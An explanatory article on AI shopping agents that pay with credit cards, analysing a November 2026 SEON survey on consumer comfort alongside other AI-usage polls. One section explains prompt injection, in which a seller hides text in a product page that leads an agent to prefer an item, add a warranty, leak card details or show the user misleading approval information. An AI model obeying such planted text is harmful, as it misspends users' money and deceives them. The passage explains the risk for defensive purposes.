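# Whether Americans Will Let AI Agents Spend Their Money: The November 2026 SEON Survey and Related Evidence

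## How an AI agent pays with a card

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can answer questions and also take actions for a user, such as filling in forms or placing orders. During 2026 several technology companies gave their agents a way to pay, usually by credit card, and banks and card companies had to decide how to treat payments that a customer wanted but a program made. In November 2026 the fraud-prevention company SEON published a survey of 2,026 US adults, half of whom were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested. The meaning of that answer depends partly on what kind of agent the respondent pictured, because agents differ in how much of a purchase they carry out and in what happens to the card number.

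### From advice to purchase

If a user asks for a desk chair, a chatbot that only recommends products lists some models and prices, and the user buys one from the shop. An agent can also open the shop's website, put a chair in the basket and fill in the delivery address. It then shows the user the item and the total, and waits for approval before any payment. An agent with more authority completes the order without waiting. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which AI "recommends", "initiates", "transacts" and finally "orchestrates".

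A requested purchase is one the user has told the agent to make. In an autonomous purchase, the agent picks the item and pays without the user approving the final order. A purchase can be both, as when a user types "buy me a decent desk chair for under $300" and the agent chooses and orders one without asking for approval.

The best-documented consumer agents of late 2026 stop for approval before paying. Meta launched Muse on September 8, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user talks to Muse in a chat window and can watch it operate a web browser on a computer in Meta's cloud. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, and Stripe says the user approves the total of every purchase in the chat. On November 13, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for US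 subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The wallet works through "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that carry out tasks for a user. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check on every purchase.

Stripe says Link also helps power payments for Grok Bot and Instinct, and its product manager Hill names OpenClaw as another agent that can use the wallet (*Giving agents the ability to pay*). Some retailers work directly with AI companies. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a partnership between Walmart and Google's Gemini assistant, and Target customers getting product ideas inside ChatGPT and buying the products in a single checkout.

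Users may not always have to approve each purchase. OpenAI expects them eventually to hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits they set on spending, category or time period, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Hill writes that Stripe plans to let people "choose when agents can act without additional approval". Wahba describes the OpenAI wallet as if it already worked this way, but OpenAI still requires users to approve each purchase and describes standing limits as a future option. For now, an agent is more likely to buy something without approval if a user has given it a card number and it has no built-in approval step.

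### One $300 order

Five parties take part in an ordinary agent purchase. The user wants the goods. The agent company, such as Meta or OpenAI, supplies the agent. The shop sells the goods. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries payment messages between banks and sets the rules for disputes. The card issuer is the bank that gave the user the card, and it decides whether to approve each payment. (American Express is both network and issuer for many of its cards.)

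Suppose a user has added a Visa card to ChatGPT Wallet and asks the agent to buy a desk chair for no more than $300, including delivery. The agent finds a chair, takes it to the shop's checkout, where the total is $300, and stops for the user's approval. The user checks the item, the total and the chosen card, then approves with Face ID or a fingerprint, which leaves a record of what the user authorized. Visa then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number. The token has its own security code and expiration date, so it works with the shop's existing checkout (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

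From here the payment follows much the same path as any other. The shop's payment processor, the firm that handles its card transactions, sends the network a request for $300. The network matches the token to the real card and checks that the payment is within the token's limits. Eco's help page *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* gives the same order of events for Mastercard. The network then sends the request to the issuer, which checks the available credit and looks for signs of fraud. The issuer can approve the payment, decline it, or ask the cardholder for a further check. If it approves, the shop confirms the order and the $300 appears on the user's ordinary card statement.

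The issuer has approved a $300 payment to a particular shop. It does not normally know which chair the user asked for, or whether the agent picked a sensible one.

The order can also fail before it reaches the bank. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026, citing security and privacy concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Bars Meta’s Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026). Shops that allow agents may still lose orders because many retailers built their fraud filters to stop automated checkout. Pogorelec notes that retailers must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. If the chair arrives broken, the user can dispute the payment with the issuer and may win a chargeback, which reverses the card payment. OpenAI says its wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Liability is harder to determine when the agent simply chose a chair badly.

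### Four ways to pay

The agent paid for the chair with a token. Agents can also pay in other ways, which differ in who handles the real card number and what the issuer can find out.

| Way of paying | Who sees the real card number | Can the issuer tell that an agent is paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Card number typed into the chat | The agent, the agent company and the shop, besides the network and issuer | Not from the number; it has to infer this from other signals |
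| Card saved with a shop | The shop or its payment provider, which already holds it; the agent need not | Usually not, since the order looks like the user's own |
| Payment token for agents | The wallet when the user adds the card, then the network and issuer; not the agent or shop | Yes, where the network ties the token to a registered agent |
| One-time virtual card | The wallet company and the user's own bank; not the agent or shop | Depends on what the wallet company passes on |

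**Typing the number into the chat** works with any agent that can fill in a form and needs no cooperation from anyone. The number then stays in the conversation, and it can be used at any shop, any number of times, up to the card's credit limit. Even for disposable cards, Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* tells developers to keep card details out of the agent's visible output, because they can persist in transcripts and logs. The issuer receives the same digits whether a person or a program typed them, but it can look for indirect signs of an agent. Some issuers evidently do, since JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer gave them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

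**With a card saved at a shop**, the agent signs in to the user's account there and presses the same button the user would. It needs the login but not the card number. Meta says Muse can sign in to a site without seeing the password, according to Techlicious. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout* reports that Meta also plans to support the password manager 1Password. The shop is better placed than the card issuer to notice the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, so a website that checks for the signature can recognize the agent. The issuer learns this only if the shop passes the information along.

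**Payment tokens** were used for contactless phone payments before AI agents existed, but tying a token to a particular agent is newer. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that when a user first adds a card to Visa's system, the user's bank verifies the person, and Visa then binds the token to one consumer, one card, one app and one device. Mastercard launched its version, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Maginative's *Mastercard Unveils Agent Pay to Let AI Agents Shop and Pay* explains that Agent Pay registers agents and identifies each transaction made through one. Mastercard promises card issuers "enhanced visibility, security, and control". These are the networks' accounts of their own products, but of the four methods, payment tokens have the clearest provision for telling the issuer about the agent.

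OpenAI says that neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details. However, the user still has to add the card to a wallet, which is also an OpenAI product. Keeping the card number from the AI model therefore does not necessarily keep it from OpenAI.

**A one-time virtual card** is a card number that works for a single purchase, which suits shops that offer only an ordinary card form. Under Stripe's procedure, the agent submits a "spend request" with the amount, the shop and a description of at least 100 characters. The user has 30 minutes to approve it. Link then returns a new card number, which the agent enters at checkout. In Stripe's worked example, the card expires 12 hours after the request. Some shops show tax or shipping only after receiving card details, so the $300 chair may cost $318, and the agent would then need a second approval from the user.

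The virtual card draws on the user's own card or bank account, so the user's bank does not deal directly with the shop. The bank can refuse the payment or require the user to confirm their identity, but how much it learns about the agent depends on Stripe. Merchants complain that the virtual card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, according to PYMNTS.

One agent may use several of these methods. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with a method the user has saved in Link, and elsewhere it gets a single-use card. A user who has let Muse use their card may have little idea which method it used.

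### Paying with a card and logging in to a bank

Letting an agent pay by card gives it less power than letting it into a bank account. A token issued for $300 at one shop can be used only at that shop, and only up to $300. An agent with a customer's bank login may be able to read balances and past transactions, move money to other accounts, and change the contact details the bank would use to warn the customer. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* documentation describes separate functions for requesting a payment credential for the agent and for requesting access to the customer's connected financial accounts.

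Banks make the same distinction, though news reports sometimes blur it. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into customer accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). That policy covers agents that log in to an account or act on it. A separate restriction, reported a month later, blocks agents from shopping with typed-in card numbers.

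US law also treats credit cards and bank accounts differently, with one set of federal rules for credit card purchases and another, Regulation E, for electronic transfers out of a bank account. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that Regulation E can leave customers who shared a bank password with an agent to bear the loss. Regulation E also applies to debit cards, because the money comes straight out of the bank account even though the payment travels over a card network. Survey questions about a "credit card" and "your bank account" therefore involve different risks, even if many respondents would not distinguish between them.

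### Prompt injection

Shopping agents face a kind of fraud that human shoppers do not, called prompt injection. Someone plants text in a page or message so that an AI agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives both the user's request and the web page's contents as text, and cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. A dishonest seller might hide a line in a chair's product description that tells agents to prefer that chair, or to add a two-year warranty to the basket.

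The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the payment method. With a typed-in card number, a successful injection could send the card details to a stranger. A token or virtual card that works only at one shop and up to $300 gives a thief much less. The agent can still make a bad choice within those limits, and the main safeguard against that is the user's approval.

But the user's approval is a reliable safeguard only if the information on the screen is accurate. In Stripe's virtual-card procedure, the agent supplies the shop's name, web address and the description that the user sees before approving, so an agent misled by planted text could in turn mislead the user. Stripe's token methods are stronger in this respect because Link identifies the seller independently. Visa also compares the attempted purchase with what the user originally asked for, according to PPC Land. That check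 should catch an agent buying a television instead of a chair, but it would be less likely to catch one buying a bad chair at the right price.

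## What the SEON survey asked and found

SEON carried out its survey online. The results below come from a news article, Bacudo's *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (2026), which the trade site CFOtech published on November 5, not from a release or report by SEON. The article gives the main percentages and a paragraph on method. It paraphrases the questions without including the questionnaire, and it omits the interview dates and the name of the firm that supplied the respondents.

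The article leads with the findings that 50% of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their "credit card details" for a requested purchase and that 68% turn to an agent for personal tasks every week or more often.

### The credit card question

As Bacudo words it, the question does not say whether the agent asks for approval before placing the order, or how it pays. If "credit card details" was SEON's own phrase, respondents may have pictured typing a card number into the chat. They would have more reason to be uncomfortable with that than with a fingerprint check and a payment token limited to $300.

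Respondents may also have had different ideas of what an AI agent is. The survey behind Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) began with a note defining its terms, but Bacudo mentions no such note in SEON's questionnaire. Without one, some people will have responded to the credit card question while thinking of a chatbot that only answers questions and doesn't make purchases.

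Bacudo does not report how the other 50% answered. Some may have been neutral or unsure rather than comfortable, since many surveys offer those options.

The headline replaced "uncomfortable", a fairly mild word, with "fear". A person can be uncomfortable for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as wanting to compare chairs personally or keep an eye on spending. The article's summary line, that half of US adults fear letting agents "spend on a credit card", also leaves out that the user had requested the purchase, which makes it sound as though SEON asked about a much broader permission.

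Discomfort varied a lot by age. The table also includes two later questions for which Bacudo gives some figures by generation.

| Generation | Uncomfortable with an agent using their card | Would share financial information | Hardly or not at all confident of recognizing a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boomers | 65% | 4% | 61% |
| Gen X | 52% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Millennials | 34% | 23% | 28% |
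| Gen Z | 47% | 22% | Not reported |

Boomers were the most uncomfortable. Gen Z adults were 13 points more likely to be uncomfortable than Millennials, which puts them closer to Gen X. By the usual definitions, Gen Z adults were about 18 to 29 at the time and Millennials about 30 to 45. The two groups gave almost the same answer about sharing financial information, so Gen Z's greater wariness seems to concern the card or the purchase more than financial data in general. Younger adults may have less experience with credit cards, or less money to cover a $300 mistake, but neither explanation can be tested with the published figures.

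Women were also more uncomfortable than men, by 56% to 43%.

SEON's *Nearly Half of Americans Don’t Trust Betting Platforms to Protect Their Data* (2026) reports similar patterns in a May 2026 survey of 588 US adults about betting on the soccer World Cup. Millennials were again the most trusting generation, with 77% of those who bet very or extremely confident that betting platforms protect their information. Among all respondents, 44% of men and 25% of women were confident. The repetition makes a fluke less likely, but the two surveys could share a flaw. If both used the same kind of panel, and that panel attracts unusually trusting Millennials, the same pattern would appear twice.

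### How precise the figures are

Even if SEON had drawn its respondents at random from all US adults, chance would have moved the results a little. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, half the width of the 95% confidence interval. (If they repeated the survey many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true figure.) For a result of 50% among 2,026 people, the simple margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,026), or about 2.2 percentage points. SEON put its questions on "guardrails" to a random half of the sample, about 1,013 people, for whom the same formula gives 3.1 points.

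The real uncertainty is larger because SEON weighted its data to the US population on nine demographic variables, giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. This corrects imbalances in the sample but makes the results noisier, because a few heavily weighted people can shift them. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, accounts for this with a "design effect", which is the variance of the actual survey divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

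Bacudo does not report a design effect for the November survey, but other surveys suggest how much weighting might widen its margins of error. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, report a weighted margin of 3.68 points for 1,000 online respondents, where the simple formula gives 3.1. SEON reported an interval of plus or minus 6 points for its World Cup survey, which also used nine weighting variables, where the simple formula gives about 4. If the November margins widened in similar proportions, they would be roughly 2.6 to 3.2 points for the full sample and 3.7 to 4.6 for the half sample. With margins that wide, "half of US adults" is a fair description of the 50%, but the survey cannot show whether slightly more or slightly less than half are uncomfortable.

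This arithmetic assumes random selection, but SEON's respondents probably came from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. SEON called the plus or minus 6 points in its World Cup survey a "credibility interval", a term that survey firms use for samples of this kind. Henning, who founded the survey firm Researchscape, says that a theoretical margin of sampling error does not apply to such samples. The credibility interval is one estimate of their precision, and a question's result will occasionally fall outside it.

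Panel bias may well matter more than chance here. People who take surveys online are probably more comfortable with new software than other adults of the same age, sex and education, so demographic weighting would not remove the difference. The survey therefore probably overstates agent use and understates discomfort, but no formula gives the size of the error.

The larger gaps between groups are still too big to put down to chance. Bacudo does not say how many people from each generation took part. If there were 400 from Gen Z and 400 Millennials, the simple margin of error on the difference between them would be about 7 points, or about 10 if weighting widened it as much as in the World Cup survey. The observed gap is 13 points. The gap between women and men is also 13 points, and it is even less likely to be due to chance because each group would have had around 1,000 people. The 5-point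 gap between Gen X and Gen Z could easily be due to chance.

### Whether weekly users are the uncomfortable ones

Bacudo writes that many consumers use agents regularly "but remain reluctant" to let them handle money. The two published percentages do not establish how many people fit both descriptions.

Of every 100 adults surveyed, 68 use an agent every week and 50 are uncomfortable with an agent using their card. The published totals don't show how many people are in both groups, so the share of weekly users who are uncomfortable could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. It is 26% if all 32 people who use agents less often or not at all are uncomfortable, because that leaves 18 uncomfortable people among the 68 weekly users. It is 74% if all 50 uncomfortable people are weekly users.

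So the share of weekly users who are uneasy about an agent paying with their card could be three-quarters or only one-quarter. The difference matters to a company trying to sell agents that shop. If the share is three-quarters, people who know agents well distrust them with money. If it is one-quarter, most of the discomfort is among people who seldom or never use an agent, and it might fade with experience.

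If use and discomfort were unrelated, 50% of weekly users would be uncomfortable. The figure is probably lower, because people who are comfortable with agents are more likely to use them. SEON could show the actual figure by publishing weekly users' answers to the card question separately.

The range also depends on the 68% figure for weekly agent use being accurate. That figure looks high, since Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of US adults had ever used a major AI tool. If only half of adults used an agent weekly, the totals would be consistent with anywhere from none to all of those users being uncomfortable.

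### What people would share with an agent

SEON also asked what information people would share with an AI agent. Location came first, at 38%, followed by purchase history and calendar access at 34% each. Only 15% would share financial information, and 32% would share nothing.

The 15% figure seems at first to conflict with the answers to the credit card question. Half of adults did not say they were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, but at most 15% would share financial information, so at least 35% must be in the first group but not the second.

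Some of them may have given a neutral answer about the card. Others may see a difference between the two requests. Letting an agent charge $300 for a chair is a single, limited act, whereas "financial information" could include a bank balance, a salary and a year of card statements. The question's format may also have mattered, because people who tick boxes on a list tend to skip items they would accept if asked about each one directly.

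Well under half of respondents would share even the most popular item. Since 68% use an agent weekly and only 38% would share their location, at least 30% of adults are weekly users who would not share it. An agent that orders a chair needs a delivery address, and one that books a restaurant needs at least a neighborhood. Either many people use agents for tasks that need very little personal information, or they share more in practice than they say they would.

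### Recognizing a scam

About 43% of respondents were not confident they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate. For example, a message in the agent's name might ask the user to sign in again to a shop that has their card on file. The agent may need the login, or a criminal may be imitating the agent. The request may also come from the user's own agent after planted text has misled it, which is called prompt injection. In that case, checking who sent the message would not help the user.

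A similar share, 39%, did not trust agents to recognize suspicious or risky situations for them.

Boomers were more than twice as likely as Millennials to have little or no confidence that they could identify a legitimate request. SEON does not appear to have tested whether respondents could actually do so. In its World Cup survey, Millennials were the most trusting generation and the most likely to have given personal information in return for a betting promotion (29%), which is some reason to be cautious about their confidence. Boomers' doubts may make them safer if they call the bank before responding.

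When SEON asked about people's main concerns, 20% named a scammer gaining access to the agent or their accounts, and 20% named the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission. Bacudo does not list the other answers. If each person could choose only one, 60% chose something else, and the missing answers might include the agent buying the wrong thing or paying too much. The published results therefore cannot show how much of the discomfort about credit cards comes from fear of fraud and how much from doubts about how well the agent shops.

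### Who should answer for a fraudulent purchase

SEON asked who should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction completed by an AI agent. The most common answer was the company behind the agent, at 65%. SEON excluded people who answered "not sure" when calculating the percentages, and Bacudo does not report how many there were.

The effect could be large. If, hypothetically, 30% of those asked were not sure, the published 65% would apply only to the remaining 70%, or about 46% of everyone asked (0.65 × 0.70).

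| Who should take responsibility | Published figure, without "not sure" | Share of everyone asked, if 30% were not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent company | 65% | 46% |
| The user | 14% | 10% |
| The shop | 11% | 8% |
| The bank or card provider | 10% | 7% |
| Not sure | Excluded | 30% |

Adults blamed the agent company more often than any of the other three parties, regardless of how many were unsure. But if more than 23% were unsure, fewer than half of all adults blamed it. Digital Transactions (2026) describes a different survey in which 50.8% held AI platforms responsible for unauthorized purchases.

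SEON's chief executive, Tamas Kadar, says consumers "have already decided who is accountable" when agent transactions go wrong, but the calculation excludes people who were undecided.

The word "fraudulent" also covers several different events. A thief might take over the user's agent and order a television. The agent might pay a fake shop for a chair that never arrives, or a real shop might trick it into adding a warranty. A respondent could reasonably blame the agent company for the takeover and the shop for the warranty, and US law does not treat all such cases alike. SEON asked who should be responsible, so the answers do not show who people would expect to cover the loss.

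### What would raise trust

When SEON asked what would increase trust, the most common answer was human support if something went wrong (50%), followed by the ability to reverse mistakes (42%) and strong identity verification (39%). Another 23% said nothing would.

Bacudo writes that half of respondents thought human support would help "most". But the four figures add up to 154%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and many who chose human support may have valued something else more. Kadar's wording, that human support would increase trust, is safer.

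These were probably among the guardrail questions that SEON put to half the sample, although the article does not identify those questions. If so, the 3-point difference between reversing mistakes and verifying identity is too small to mean much. The 8-point lead for human support is more likely to be real.

People who chose the first two answers want a remedy if something goes wrong. Card users already have a partial one, the chargeback. Some respondents may not have known this, or may have doubted that a bank would side with them after they let an agent shop for them.

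Half of adults are uncomfortable with an agent using their card, but only 23% say nothing would increase their trust. This means at least 27% of adults, just over half of the uncomfortable group, are uncomfortable but do not rule out trusting agents more, subject to sampling error in both figures. More trust would not necessarily make them willing to let an agent use their card.

### SEON's interest in the answers

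SEON sells fraud prevention, identity verification and related software to banks, payment companies, retailers and gambling sites. It was already promoting ways to deal with AI agents before the survey appeared. On September 2 it presented a webinar on detecting them, according to Merchant Risk Council's *Your Fraud Stack Wasn't Built for AI Agents* (2026). *Seon adds new fraud signals to find links between suspicious accounts* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the company expanded its platform later that month to more than 1,100 signals for linking suspicious accounts. SEON also sells Know Your Agent, which Disrupts' *SEON expands Know Your Agent to approve trusted AI agents in real time* describes as a way for businesses to verify and approve agents acting for customers.

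Kadar's comment ties the survey to SEON's business. He says companies need to "tell a helpful agent from a harmful one before money moves", and that SEON's risk signals can help them do it.

A sponsor with something to sell can influence a survey through its choice of questions, answer options and results to publicize. Several of SEON's questions were about fraud, suspicious requests and who takes the blame. If those came before the credit card question, they could have made respondents more wary and raised the 50% figure, but Bacudo does not give the order. The options for what would increase respondents' trust included "strong identity verification," which SEON sells. The choice of which results to publicize matters most for the "not sure" answers and the missing card figures for weekly users, either of which might have made a less striking story.

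The differences between groups are harder to explain this way. Any discomfort caused by alarming questions would probably have appeared among both men and women, and among both Gen Z and Millennials. SEON also has no obvious commercial reason to want Gen Z to appear warier than Millennials.

Some of the results are not very convenient for SEON. Identity verification came third, behind human support and the ability to reverse mistakes, and the wish to reverse mistakes is even somewhat at odds with SEON's software for fighting chargebacks. Only 21% of people with an opinion blamed the shop or the bank for a fraudulent purchase, although shops and banks are the customers SEON is trying to persuade. The 50% figure also does not look inflated compared with other research. Consumer Reports, which does not sell fraud software, found between 56% and 74% of Americans at least somewhat uncomfortable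 with each of five possible uses of AI agents.

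## How many Americans use AI agents

SEON's other headline figure, that 68% of US adults use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, is harder to reconcile with outside research than the 50%. The Rutgers-led researchers surveyed 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, and found that 72% had ever used at least one major AI tool. If both figures were right, about 94% of people who had ever tried such a tool would use an agent every week (68 ÷ 72). Yet only 27% of adults in the Rutgers survey used AI daily. By coincidence, 68% is also the share in that survey who used AI for personal purposes, with any tool and however rarely.

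The two surveys are consistent only if they differ in some other way. SEON's respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots, or the assistants built into phones and search engines, as agents. SEON's panel may have overrepresented keen AI users. Or use may have risen sharply in the roughly three months between the surveys. All three could be true, but they would account for very different shares of the 68%.

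### Having tried AI, using it weekly and letting it act

From February 17 to 23, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. About 34% of adults used one several times a week or more. Another 15% chose "less often", which would include anyone who uses a chatbot once a week, so weekly use was between 34% and 49%.

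Other pollsters got higher figures at about the same time. SSRS (2026), a survey firm, found in February that 52% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, more than the share in Pew's survey who ever use a chatbot. Ipsos (2026) found 50% in a March survey of 2,021 adults for the research group Epoch AI. All three used probability samples, so the difference probably comes from the questions. Ipsos showed people a list of products, several of which also work inside other software. A follow-up question, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), asked how people had reached those products. It found that 47% of Gemini users had seen an AI summary above their Google results, and 61% of Copilot users had used it inside a program such as Word or Excel. Someone who had only read a search summary could therefore count as an AI user in the Ipsos survey and truthfully tell Pew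 that they don't use chatbots.

By May, weekly use had reached 65%, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports the same percentage for the same dates, probably from the same fieldwork, so the two figures are probably not independent evidence. It describes the 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025, but the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) got the 52% by asking whether people "ever use" large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Comparing that with past-week use understates the growth.

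These figures include use at work, while SEON asked about personal tasks, so its figure should be lower. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It found that in November 2025, 37% of adults used AI for "personal activities" daily or weekly, and 38% never did.

Only the Ipsos survey asked about AI that acts for the user. Among the 1,032 people who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used a system that "autonomously completed tasks", or about 4.5% of all adults. Ipsos did not ask the other half of the sample, but few of them had probably used such a system, since they had gone a week without any AI. Because the question covered any past use, the share using such a system every week was presumably smaller. Asking AI what to buy was much more common, with 30% of respondents in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), from early April, having used AI for product recommendations.

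| What the survey measured | Pollster | Sample | Dates | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used a major AI tool | Rutgers University | Opt-in, 5,154 | July 5–Aug. 1, 2026 | 72% |
| Ever use a chatbot | Pew Research Center | Probability, 5,119 | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 49% |
| Use a chatbot several times a week or more | Pew Research Center | Probability, 5,119 | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 34% |
| Use AI for personal activities daily or weekly | NORC | Probability, 1,090 | Nov. 7–9, 2025 | 37% |
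| Used an AI service in the past week | Ipsos | Probability, 2,021 | March 3–6, 2026 | 50% |
| Used an AI platform in the past week | SSRS | Probability, about 1,000 | May 14–18, 2026 | 65% |
| Ever used AI that completed tasks autonomously | Ipsos | Probability, 1,032 past-week AI users | March 3–6, 2026 | About 4.5%, if nobody else had |

### What people count as an agent

Pew also asked the same people how often they use chatbots and how often they "interact with" artificial intelligence. While 34% used a chatbot several times a week or more, 66% said they interacted with AI that often. The second, vaguer question was enough to produce a figure very close to SEON's.

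People who define AI agents broadly could count many tools they already use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results and about a third have a smart speaker. Someone who tells a speaker to set a timer has, in a sense, had software carry out a personal task. Few Americans seem to have a more precise idea of what an agent is. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named agents.

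Even within the Ipsos survey, the share of adults who count as agent users depends on the definition. About 4.5% had used an autonomous system. About 24% had asked an AI to search the web for them, which could count as agent use because searching is a kind of action. The broadest definition, anyone who had used AI in the past week, gives 50%.

The word "agent" is ambiguous in other surveys too. Rainie and Anderson report that 20% of language-model users, and 36% of those aged 18 to 29, had "built their own custom AI agent". Two months earlier, only 9% of weekly AI users told Ipsos they had ever used an autonomous agent. Building an agent ought to be rarer than using one. Many of the builders had probably saved some instructions in a chatbot. Several companies let customers do this, and some people would reasonably call the result an agent.

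It would help if questionnaires defined "agent" at the start. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defined "AI service" as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and separated personal use from paid work, but did not define an agent. YouGov's April question on how often people use AI tools listed agents alongside chatbots, voice assistants and recommendation systems. Among questions about use, Ipsos's answer option comes closest to a definition, and it produced by far the lowest number.

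If most of the weekly users in SEON's survey were thinking of chatbots, its two headline findings are easier to reconcile. Someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes every week has never let one pay for anything, and may well be uncomfortable with the idea.

### Opt-in panels and probability samples

For a probability sample, the pollster chooses whom to invite. Ipsos recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so people cannot join just because they enjoy surveys or like technology. Many people decline the invitation, which can still bias the results, but the pollster knows each household's chance of selection. Members of an opt-in panel volunteer, often for small rewards, and the survey firm picks enough of them to fill quotas for age, sex and other traits.

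SEON's sample was probably opt-in, which would tilt it towards people at ease with software. Pew, by contrast, interviews some of its panel by telephone. The Rutgers sample was also opt-in, so the 72% may be too high, which would make SEON's 68% even harder to accept as a measure of how many people use agents.

Two Epoch AI polls suggest how large the effect could be. *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from November and December 2025, found that 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60%) had used AI in the past week. When Epoch AI switched to the Ipsos probability panel in March, the figure was 50%, even though AI use was generally rising. The comparison is rough because the 60% is unweighted and the earlier poll aimed to represent registered voters.

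Opt-in samples can also produce low estimates. SurveyMonkey's *AI Sentiment study* (2026), which used a nonprobability panel, found that 33% of Americans used AI daily or weekly in the first quarter of the year, well below the 50% that Ipsos found in March. Question wording can evidently affect the results as much as the source of the sample.

Careless answers also distort survey results, especially when the behavior is rare. Suppose 5% of adults use an agent every week, and a tenth of the sample clicks "yes" or "no" at random. The careful respondents contribute 4.5 points (0.9 × 5%) and the careless ones 5 points (0.1 × 50%), so the survey result is 9.5%, almost double the true figure. Pollsters can catch some careless respondents. Epoch AI's October poll, for example, listed a fictitious AI service, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to have used it. But random clicking could not turn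 5% into 68%, because even if everyone in the sample clicked at random, only about 50% would answer "yes".

Weighting corrects the mix of people in a sample but not a bias within each group. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, and 65% of the younger half and 40% of the older half use AI weekly, or 52.5% overall. If the panel attracts AI enthusiasts, the figures among its members might be 80% and 55%. Weighting the two age groups to their correct sizes would then give 67.5%, which is still 15 points too high.

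The Rutgers researchers weighted by internet use as well as demographics, which should remove part of the bias. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) lists education, income, 2024 vote and party among its weights. Its design effect was only 1.02, so the weighting made little correction and hardly widened the margin of error. Pollsters would most like to weight by enthusiasm for AI, but no census measures it.

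### How fast use grew in 2026

AI use as a whole rose quickly. Edison Research (2026), which runs its series with SSRS, found that the share of adults using some form of AI weekly grew from 52% in February to 65% in May, an increase of more than 35.6 million people. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that the share using AI at least six days a week went from 8% in March to 19% in August. However, Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* found that frequent use of chatbot-like tools had been flat since the previous November. Still, after 65% in May, a weekly figure of 68% in the autumn would not be surprising.

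Growth is a much weaker explanation if "agent" means software that carries out tasks. Going from 4.5% in March to 68% by early November would mean about 170 million new users in eight months. That is nearly twice the pace of the February-to-May increase, which Edison Research called "monumental", and it would have had to last more than twice as long. Meta's Muse reached the public only in September.

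The broad reading of "agent" therefore explains most of the gap. A panel that leaned towards AI users could have added several percentage points, and so could growth since the summer, but neither comes close to explaining the gap without the broad reading.

### A range for weekly use

The 2026 surveys suggest that roughly 50% to 70% of adults were using AI of some kind weekly by November. SEON's 68% is near the top of that range. It is believable as a measure of overall AI use, but perhaps a little high for personal tasks alone.

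No poll cited here measured weekly use of agents that act for people, so any range is an estimate. The best starting point is the March finding that 4.5% had ever used an agent. If fewer than half of them used one every week, and use has not grown since, the weekly figure would be about 2%, which is surely too low after a year of new products. For a high estimate, suppose the share who had ever used an agent grew as fast as near-daily AI use, which multiplied by about 2.4 between March and August. At that rate, 4.5% would become about 18% by November. This estimate is generous because it counts all of them as weekly users.

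A range of about 2% to 20% therefore seems reasonable, though the upper end is less certain because agents may have spread faster than AI in general. Even 20% would be less than a third of SEON's figure. Agent companies could narrow the range by publishing how many US customers have an agent complete a task in a typical week, counting people rather than accounts and excluding conversations where the software only answered a question.

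## How other surveys put the question

Other organizations began asking people about letting AI agents handle money in September 2025, before SEON did. The share comfortable with the idea ranges from about a quarter to 70%, but the questions differ in what the agent buys, whether the user approves the order and how much the agent may spend. Opinion looks steadier than the headlines suggest when those differences are taken into account.

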